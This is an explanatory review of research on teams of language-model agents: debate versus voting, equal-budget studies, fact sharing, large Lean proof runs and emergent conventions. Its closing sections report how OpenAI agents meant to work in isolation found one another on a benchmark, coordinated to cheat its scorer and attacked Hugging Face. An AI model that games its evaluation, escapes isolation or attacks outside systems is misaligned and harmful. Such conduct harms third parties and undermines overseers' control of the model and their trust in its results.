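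This was one of nine published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single run and the study also reported a baseline with several independent samples. Against that baseline, 53 of the 123 gains disappeared or became losses, though most of those 53 were small enough to be noise. Across 474 comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and failed to come out ahead in 74%. These figures don't estimate how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits. That selection doesn't affect comparisons within a single study, such as the one by Choi and colleagues.

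Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a controlled experiment with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies debated for three rounds and reached 56.7% accuracy with 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers reached 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but the vote used fewer tokens. When agents received messages about a different question instead of their peers' messages, accuracy was still 55.0%, so the content of the discussion contributed little. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when five agents answered independently.

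Stronger models and other forms of discussion give similar results. He et al. tested debate, a shared message board, and a coordinator that delegates subtasks on six benchmarks where every agent had the same information. None of the three beat a vote that used the same amount of computation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, teams of four larger agents scored about 90%, against a pass@n of about 95%, and did not reliably beat even a single agent. A larger model that reviewed smaller agents' answers and chose among them did beat the vote. This gain came from a better judge selecting among existing answers, so pass@n still limits accuracy.

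A simple model in *PACE* explains how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability 0.3, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability 0.1. If a fraction *p* of the agents are right before the round, the expected change is

0.3 × (1 − *p*) − 0.1 × *p*

The share of right agents stops changing when *p* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. A group that starts at 90% falls to 84% after one round and to 80.4% after two, because far more agents can be misled than corrected. A group that starts at 50% rises to 60% and then to 66%. Both approach 75%, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its mind as a right one.

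The model treats the two probabilities as fixed, but real agents are probably harder to mislead when most of their peers are right. It also describes the average agent, not the group's vote. The vote can become less accurate even while the average agent improves, because agents that copy one another no longer make the independent errors that the jury theorem requires.

### One agent with the whole budget

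When the most common answer can't be found by counting, as with a long report or a sequence of actions, the natural comparison for a team is one agent that works for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams on questions that require chaining several facts together, such as the birthplace of a film's director. They capped "thinking tokens", the text a model generates while reasoning before it answers. The single agent could use the whole allowance in one call, while each team had to divide it among its members. The five team designs included a debate, a chain of agents that each took one step, and a panel with roles such as solver and sceptic.

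With an allowance of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, while the teams averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best team design scored 42.3%. The teams did better only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either side to reason usefully. The single agent often left much of its allowance unused, so it matched the teams while using fewer tokens.

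Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If an agent writes a message using only the material it has, the message can't contain more information about the answer than that material does. An ideal reader of all the material can therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

Real models do not make perfect use of the text they are given, so Tran and Kiela corrupted that text to see when a chain of agents would outperform a single agent. When they replaced 30% of it with random tokens, the single agent was still ahead. At 70% the chain was clearly better, perhaps because working in separate steps helped it filter out misleading content. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the chain ahead. The study covers only text questions, without tools, and its token counts for Google's Gemini models are approximate.

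Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, studied agents that use tools and act over many steps. They ran 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks, and five designs: a single agent and four kinds of team. Teams and single agents had the same maximum number of reasoning steps in total. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the preprint of the same study, gives the results for each benchmark, with changes relative to the single agent's score:

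| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks often took only a few steps, each depending on the one before, such as looking up a recipe, moving the ingredients and crafting the item. The teams still split these steps among several agents and used much of their budget on messages.

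Extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent's accuracy exceeded about 45%. Kim and colleagues derive this figure from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × *P*, where *P* is the single agent's accuracy on a standardised scale. The effect becomes negative above *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to 45% accuracy. The figure is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even so, in 94% of validation configurations on the software and command-line benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The table supports that description, since office tasks are an exception above the threshold, and below it a poorly chosen team still did much worse than one agent.

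The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in performance on held-out configurations. A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so measures of how the agents coordinated add very little. But the full version ranks designs better, and it correctly predicts the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations.

Although the teams and the single agent took equal numbers of steps, Kim and colleagues estimate that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. The extra tokens make the teams' losses more convincing, but they may also explain some of the gain in financial analysis. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a larger loss when two agents share a coding job. According to the computer scientist Diyi Yang, today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in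 pairs.

### Facts that no agent holds alone

The theoretical case for a single agent depends on that agent having all the facts. When the facts are split among agents, communication can give them facts that they could not work out alone, however much computation they used.

Suppose three agents each hold one private bit, a 0 or a 1 from a fair coin flip, and have to say whether the sum of the three bits is odd or even. An agent that knows only its own bit has to guess, because the other two bits are equally likely to have an odd or an even sum. Two agents that compare their bits also have to guess, because the answer still depends on the third. Only an agent that knows all three bits can be certain of the answer. This is an example of synergy, which is information that several agents hold jointly and none of them holds alone.

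A majority vote among the three guesses is right half the time. Pass@3 is 87.5%, but only because three random guesses between two answers usually include the right one, and nobody can tell which guess is right. Agents that exchange their bits are right every time, but agents that exchange only their conclusions gain nothing, since each conclusion is a random guess.

He and colleagues found a similar difference between facts and conclusions in HiddenBench, a set of 65 decision problems. Four agents all held the same shared facts, which pointed to a wrong option, and each also held some private facts. The right option became clear only when the agents combined their private facts. The agents were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba.

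| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy | Cost in lone agents | Pass@n at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
| The same, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 | 73.2% |
| Facts with comments attached | 88.1% | 7.9 | 69.1% |
| Private facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |

The agents did best when they passed on facts without arguing about them, and this method also used the least computation of any in the table. In the debates, agents drew conclusions from incomplete facts, and other agents adopted those conclusions in place of the facts they lacked. Comments attached to the facts also did some harm, because a bad argument could mislead even an agent that had all the evidence.

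One agent that received all the facts and the same budget scored 94.2%, about the same as the best team. Communication therefore made up for a handicap the experimenters had created by dividing the facts among the agents. A designer who can give one agent all the facts has little reason to build this team. The team is more useful when privacy or distance keeps the facts apart, or when there is too much material for one agent to read.

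He and colleagues tested the last case with DocSweep, where the answer is spread over more documents than any one agent can read in full. Three agents read different documents and a fourth combined their findings. This team was right 93.0% of the time, compared with a pass@n of about 17%. Agents that had to organise themselves opened many of the same documents and were right only 20.0% of the time.

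Agents given different facts don't always share them. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with split facts, all the agents disclosed all their private facts on only 6% of the problems. Their debates reached 18.2% accuracy, while a vote among 30 lone answers scored 1.0%. Beating that vote is a weak achievement, because the voters lacked the information they needed and the shared facts misled nearly all of them. The debates did worse than guessing among the four options, which would average 25%, and a single agent with all the facts scored 92.5%.

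### Sharing discoveries during a long search

Agents that start with identical information can also learn different things by exploring. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games in which players must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked without a manager or fixed roles and posted findings, failures and code in a shared directory. They were told to start with different approaches, adopt another agent's approach only after it had clearly produced a better result, and even then keep some variation of their own.

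Teams of three finished 4.6% of the games and teams of five finished 8.0%. Three independent agents finished 1.4% and five finished 2.2%, counting a game as finished if any one of them finished it (pass@n). Park and colleagues needed 13 independent agents to match the teams of three and 33 to match the teams of five. Each team generated nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but the groups of 13 and 33 used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams they matched. The teams therefore beat independent agents even after accounting for their extra tokens.

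The gains came from a few games. Teams of five finished only four of the 25 games at all. In one of them, LP85, they succeeded in 65% of trials, while none of 64 lone agents did. In another, FT09, teams of three succeeded in 90% of trials. Because the overall rate is an average over 25 games, FT09 alone accounts for 3.6 of the 4.6 percentage points for teams of three. The figure of 13 independent agents therefore depends heavily on one game, and a different set of games could give a very different ratio.

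Park and colleagues tested in two games whether working longer could make up for a lack of communication, and it did not. In SB26, a lone agent with five times the usual number of actions never finished, while the team of five finished in 15% of trials. But when five agents shared one agent's usual number of actions, they did worse than the lone agent in both games. Independent agents also led in the main experiment until each agent had generated about 400,000 tokens.

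Two engineering problems gave similar results. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is roughly the fraction of the rectangle that the tiles fill. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945 after three hours, and the best of 60 lone agents, with the same total working time, scored 0.883. The best earlier result was 0.894. In the winning run, the agents built on one another's work. One agent proposed placing each tile where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow. A second rebuilt the idea from the written description and made it fast enough for a much more thorough search, and a third extended the rule to count contact with the walls.

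In the second problem, agents had four days to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Four communicating copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a program of 1,957 bytes. The best program from four copies working alone was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes. Both comparisons use the best runs, so they indicate what a team can discover but not how well a typical team does.

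In all these tasks, the agents could measure whether they were making progress. Park and colleagues found no such advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the feedback doesn't reliably show which partial solution is better. Two communicating agents beat one attempt there, but not two independent attempts.

The conformity model helps explain why measurement matters. A test that blocks nine out of ten changes from right to wrong lowers the probability of such a change from 0.1 to 0.01. This raises the accuracy above which discussion does harm from 75% to 0.3 / 0.31, or about 97%.

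Sonnet 4.6 finished fewer than 1% of the games alone, which left plenty of room for improvement. Park and colleagues chose the model partly for that reason, and note that newer models succeed easily on this benchmark. A team of those newer models could improve little on one working alone, which is consistent with the threshold Kim and colleagues found.

### What messages carry and what they cost

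In the positive results, unlike in the debates, the agents had different information to share. HiddenBench gave them different facts, and in the grid games they discovered different facts by playing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if no agent has evidence beyond what they all share, no conversation can add information about the answer. Discussion can then help only by applying more computation to the problem, and so far voting has usually been a better use of that computation.

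Adding agents to a vote lowers its error rate, but not below the share of questions on which most of them fail together. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare this limit with that of one agent that thinks for correspondingly longer, which is the share of questions it gets wrong however long it thinks. With enough computation, the method with the lower limit is more accurate. Combining different models might make their errors less correlated, but this doesn't always improve accuracy much. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed two small models, the correlation fell substantially, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

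Losses from passing work between agents matter most in long tasks. A single agent carries everything it has read and written, and may make more mistakes as this material grows. Anchan and Sen call this loss the attention tax. A fresh agent that starts from a short note avoids it, but the note may omit something, and they call that loss the handoff tax. The attention tax rises with every step, so its total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the total handoff tax grows only in proportion to the number of handoffs. Splitting the work therefore helps only in tasks above a certain length, if it helps at all.

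In the simplest version, a fresh agent takes over after every step. Each step adds *k* tokens to the single agent's material, and each token raises the loss per step by *λ*. (Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that losses over several steps add up.) A handover costs *h* and uses a note of *s* tokens. The chain of agents is more reliable when the number of steps exceeds

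2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*)

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that checks a financial ledger. If *k* = 400, *s* = 300, *λ* = 0.000005 and *h* = 0.02, the threshold is 21.5 transactions, so splitting the work is worthwhile from 22 transactions onwards. If additional material doesn't affect the agent's accuracy, *λ* is zero and handovers are never worthwhile, which is the situation Tran and Kiela's theorem describes.

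They then tested the approach on computer-generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when it had less than 2,000 tokens of material, and on 71% when it had more than 36,000. In the team, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions. They used these failure rates and separate measurements of handovers to calculate how often each system should process a whole ledger correctly. The success rates exclude percentage fees, because an earlier mistake in the balance makes every later fee wrong.

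| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The predictions are good, but the experiment didn't test the switching point, which the calculation put at 10 transactions, because even the shortest ledger was longer than that. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after finishing the runs. The two systems generated about the same amount of text at 100 transactions, but the team generated twice as much at 20, so only the 100-transaction comparison comes close to an equal token budget.

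Anchan and Sen point out that, in their model, a single agent that periodically clears its working material and continues from its own notes is equivalent to the team. A designer should therefore try this before building a team, unless parts of the job can run at the same time or need different information.

How well the work is divided also matters. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that included a task with investors' transactions buried in long tables of prices. When experts divided the work by investor and gave each part to separate agents, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 57.0% with voting to 96.5%, at 16% higher cost. Frameworks that divided the work automatically gained at most 6.6 points and cost about two to five times as much as voting. With the older GPT-4o, even the experts' design raised accuracy only from 22.1% to 22.6%, probably because that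 model failed too often on the individual parts.

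## What have teams of hundreds or thousands of agents achieved?

The teams in those experiments seldom had more than five members. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic ran far larger ones, and the three largest documented projects are all in mathematics. All three used Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. A team of about 10,000 agents solved a famous open problem. Two others, one with dozens of agents and one with 1,000, rewrote a known proof in Lean.

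### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that it can. The agents constructed a flow that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks. The fluid's speed grows without limit, but its energy stays finite.

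OpenAI started on 1 September with all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others looked for a case where it breaks down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

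One of the easier problems on the list concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by finding a flow that breaks down with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. During the run, it switched the agents to a further-trained version of their model. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to other groups. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared this to a bumblebee cross-pollinating the groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received ideas this way, so some of the most important coordination came from outside the group.

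The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the internal one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. OpenAI's announcement mentions no other check on errors. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or one message per 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, most of that output came from agents working alone.

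The result led to a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He alleges that OpenAI turned to the version with an outside force after it learned of their work, Scientific American reported. OpenAI says it acted on a rumour and saw none of their work before they released it, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

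### Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any integer *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Proofs written for people skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of earlier results, but a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, must include those steps and results. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete Lean proof based on a simplified version of Wiles's argument. Anthropic reported in September that the agents took 11 days, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced 13 million lines of Lean.

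Agents can work on three parts of the proof at once because each part needs only the others' conclusions. A solution to Fermat's equation would produce an unusual object called the Frey curve. One part of the proof shows that this curve has a property called irreducibility. Another shows that it is "modular", meaning that it corresponds to a certain kind of function. The third uses both facts to derive a function that cannot exist.

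Even so, the first attempts failed. The agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), by Columbia University's DAPLab. The group's platform, also called Prove2Me, solved the problem. It keeps a graph in which every theorem statement links to the smaller statements that its proof relies on. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and others can look up which statements are ready to work on. The platform checks each proof on the assumption that the statements below it are true, so an agent can finish a high-level argument before anyone has proved the details. On the eleventh evening, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

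The graph works like the blackboard in a blackboard system. Its dependencies narrow down what to do next, which eases the problem of control that Singh considered the serious difficulty with such systems. People wrote none of the mathematics, though a researcher occasionally set priorities.

Lean rejects faulty proofs, but it doesn't detect when an unproved statement is false. Agents can waste a lot of work trying to prove a false statement, so other agents usually checked each statement first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that one agent approved on the basis of an argument. A second agent found a counterexample by working through a specific case before anyone tried to prove the lemma. On the ninth day, agents corrected another false statement and finished the whole branch containing it within three hours.

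Because Prove2Me checks statements one at a time, Anthropic later rebuilt the entire proof as a single project. It also checked the proof with nanoda, an independently written version of the program at the core of Lean. A second checker is useful because the first may have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug the company found in Lean that let a very short, bogus proof of the same theorem pass as verified.

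Working in separate files kept the agents from interfering with one another but also led to a lot of repetition. According to an assessment Claude wrote after the run, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. More than 300 files declare the same basic lemma.

### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

In November, Anthropic reproduced the proof with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents received the final theorem and 59 milestones to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier project. Anthropic told the lead agent to split up the problem and assign the parts to the 999 helpers, but gave no other guidance on how to organise.

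The agents shared information through an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Each agent wrote its proofs in a private copy of the project and submitted them to a shared version, where an automatic grader checked them with Lean. The team finished in 28.7 hours, and its proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

In earlier trials with about 100 agents on one shared machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the final run, every agent had its own small virtual machine.

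These machines had no internet access, which was also a safety measure. Another program checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Isolation had become urgent after July, when OpenAI agents broke into an outside company's systems during a security test.

### What the runs cost

Neither company has published its exact costs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars". The list prices of public models allow a rough comparison.

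| Run | Agents | Time to proof | Output tokens | Output at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| Fermat, first run | dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | $240,000 |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion | $80,000 |

The first estimate comes from Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) and uses GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens. The other two use $40, the price that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives for the newer Claude model. The internal models in the first two runs may have cost more or less to operate than these prices suggest, and none of the estimates includes the cost of the text that the agents read. OpenAI also used about 170 billion output tokens on the other problems it attempted. The programmer Simon Willison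 puts the list price of the whole effort at $15 million.

### How much did the team contribute?

A proof checker makes it easier for agents working alone to succeed. Because Lean can check whether a proof is correct, these teams should be compared with pass@*n* rather than a majority vote. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether many separate attempts by a strong model could have solved Navier–Stokes or whether the agents needed one another's ideas.

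The strength of the model clearly mattered. OpenAI began the project because its new model had suddenly advanced on its benchmarks, and fewer than 100 agents were enough to solve the Euler problem. The second Fermat team, which ran on a newer model, used a third of the tokens. But it also started with 47 proved lemmas and a list of milestones, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from the newer model.

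The first Fermat project failed without the dependency graph and succeeded with it, which is the best evidence that organisation mattered. This is stronger evidence for the value of the graph than for the value of having many agents. Anthropic found the graph particularly helpful because it made up for the agents' unreliable memory and let them work in parallel. A single agent working through the same graph for much longer would also have had the memory benefit.

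To separate these causes, researchers would need to repeat one project several times with the same model, the same tools and the same total number of tokens, but organise the work differently:

- One agent works through the shared graph alone.
- A thousand agents each attempt the whole problem without communicating.
- A thousand agents each get a fixed part of the problem, again without communicating.
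- A thousand agents work as a full team.

The full team's lead over the best of the other three would measure what interaction added. Repeating the test with an older model would show how much the model contributed, and withholding Lean until the end would show how much the checker contributed. No such comparison appears to exist for any of the three projects. A large company could probably afford to repeat the second Fermat run with these changes. Navier–Stokes is no longer a good test because future models may learn the published solution in training.

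Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison, with an experiment on software security. The main figures are given in a Chinese summary of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026). Forty-five agents with a shared forum looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and found 266, using about 27 million output tokens. Agents working independently in parallel found 21 with about 6.5 million tokens. The team therefore used roughly 100,000 tokens per vulnerability, and the independent agents used 310,000.

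About half of the team's findings, however, came from code outside the core directories, which the independent agents had no instructions to search. Within the core directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per finding. The team's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to look, and independent agents with the same freedom might have narrowed the gap. The two methods found largely different vulnerabilities, with only 12 in common, so using both would have found more than either alone.

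### Naam's case against large teams

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that adding agents mostly helps solve problems sooner. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He is responding to forecasts that huge numbers of AI agents doing research will improve AI faster and faster. These forecasts assume much larger gains from parallel work than anyone has measured. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he acknowledges that there is little data and the returns could change.

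Much of the evidence supports him. In the equal-budget comparisons, extra agents rarely helped when they all had the same information. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two models on a coding benchmark at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. The second Fermat run also fits his view, since its main advance was reproducing a known result about nine times faster.

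Adding agents can improve results as well as speed. Park and colleagues found in their grid games that agents that can test their discoveries and build on them sometimes reach results that independent copies don't, even when the copies get more attempts or longer runs.

Speed can also determine whether a problem gets solved at all. If all 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed about a century to do the same work. Few people would start a project that long, so a team that finishes in four days makes a practical difference even if it is no more intelligent than its members. A team only gains this speed if the problem can be divided, and Naam is right that many problems may not be.

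The Navier–Stokes proof is a breakthrough by a very large team on one of the hardest problems in mathematics, which counts against the strongest version of Naam's claim. His claim about diminishing returns could still be true, because nobody knows what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved with the same model and the same hints. Naam's prediction is also uncertain, because he extends curves from small experiments to a billion agents, and those experiments can't show how well much larger teams might learn to divide their work.

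## What collective behaviour appears that nobody designed?

OpenAI and Anthropic told their mathematics agents to cooperate and gave them a way to do it. Language-model agents can also develop norms, leaders and shared projects that nobody asked for. The simplest cases come from laboratory games, where researchers know exactly what they told each agent. The most elaborate case is the July 2026 security test, in which OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation found one another, organised themselves and attacked an outside company.

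### Conventions without a leader

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. The groups usually had 24 agents, all copies of one language model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions listed the results of its last five games and described a game between two players, without mentioning a group.

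In the first games, agents had no history to go on and rarely matched, but by about round 15 whole groups were using a single letter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents all did this, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 needed a similar number of rounds. The points for matching probably matter, because in other experiments, where agents had no incentive to agree, group size limited whether they reached consensus.

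Each model's groups favoured particular letters, even though every letter earns the same reward and so should win equally often over many runs. Some of these preferences clearly came from the individual agents. With the full alphabet to choose from, single agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did groups. But groups also had favourites when new agents, tested alone, showed no detectable preference.

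Flint Ashery and colleagues traced one of these biases in Llama 3.1 by reducing the choice to the letters Q and M. Agents with no memory picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. They picked it 48.7% of the time in the second game and 56.3% in the third. Agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched, and after one mismatch they switched to their partner's. The bias appeared after two mismatches, when agents that had switched from M to Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had switched from M's rival Q to M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, matched more often, and spread.

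In a sense, then, each agent does carry the bias, but only in how it reacts to certain histories. Testing a new agent can't reveal the bias, because a new agent has no history. To find such a bias, a designer has to test agents with the kinds of history they would get in a group, or run the group.

The researchers also tested how hard it is to overturn a convention. After a group had agreed, they introduced agents that always used the other letter. The whole group switched if there were enough of these committed agents. In theoretical models the threshold lies between 10% and 40% of the group, and laboratory experiments with people support a figure of about 25%. For language models the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. In the 48-member Llama 3 groups, 2% is a single agent. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned their weaker letter even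 without committed agents.

These thresholds depend on the test settings as well as the model. Llama 3 agents remembered three games and the others five, and for most models a reversal counted only if it happened within 30 rounds. Still, the thresholds vary so widely that a designer who relied on the human figure of 25% could greatly overestimate or underestimate them.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have repeated material from their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most models identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation code narrows an agent's options to the matched letter after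 a match, which makes further matches more likely.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models answered as if there were only two players, who should keep their letter once they match. In a group, different pairs match on different letters, so the group would never agree if every agent kept the first letter it matched on. Knowledge of the game doesn't explain the reversals either, because the textbook advice is to keep a convention that works.

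This answer works well for the collective bias and the reversals, because no textbook predicts that the models will settle on M rather than Q. Convergence itself is less remarkable, since even very simple programs with no understanding of language converge in the naming game, and it would have been surprising if the models had failed to.

### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder problem than agreeing on a letter, because each agent gains individually by doing what harms the group. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below five tons the fishery collapses for good. Two other versions of the game replace the fish with pasture and clean river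 water.

If five agents each catch 10 tons from a lake holding 100, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100 by the next month. If each catches 12 tons, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, too little for another 60-ton catch. A small excess is therefore enough to destroy the fishery within a few months, although no agent intends this. The collapse is an example of the disruptive emergence described earlier.

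GPT-4o groups did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did. Conversation between the agents reduced overuse by 21%. When a selfish newcomer joined a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, the resource's survival rate fell to 33.3%, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Groups survived longer when each agent also read a reminder of what would happen if everyone took too much. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which includes the sustainable limit for that month. The agents therefore received both a moral principle and the answer to a calculation, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two they had lacked. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may manage the lake much better.

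### How isolated agents found one another

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit a specified software weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. The fullest account of what happened is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

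The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

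The agents' main project was to fool the program that would score them. Within hours they had worked out the answers the benchmark expected, but they had also read its published description and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. (Here "believed" means only that they stated this claim and acted on it.) OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, and their large and inventive research effort was unnecessary. The attack grew out of that effort, since most participants in the attack hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face's systems.

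### Coordinators, recruits and rules

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger computing budget. The report calls it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI had part of its name removed. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and left the work to it. PHASEONE[big] concluded in its reasoning that it should delegate, and it sent hundreds of assignments. While it was active, these made up about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

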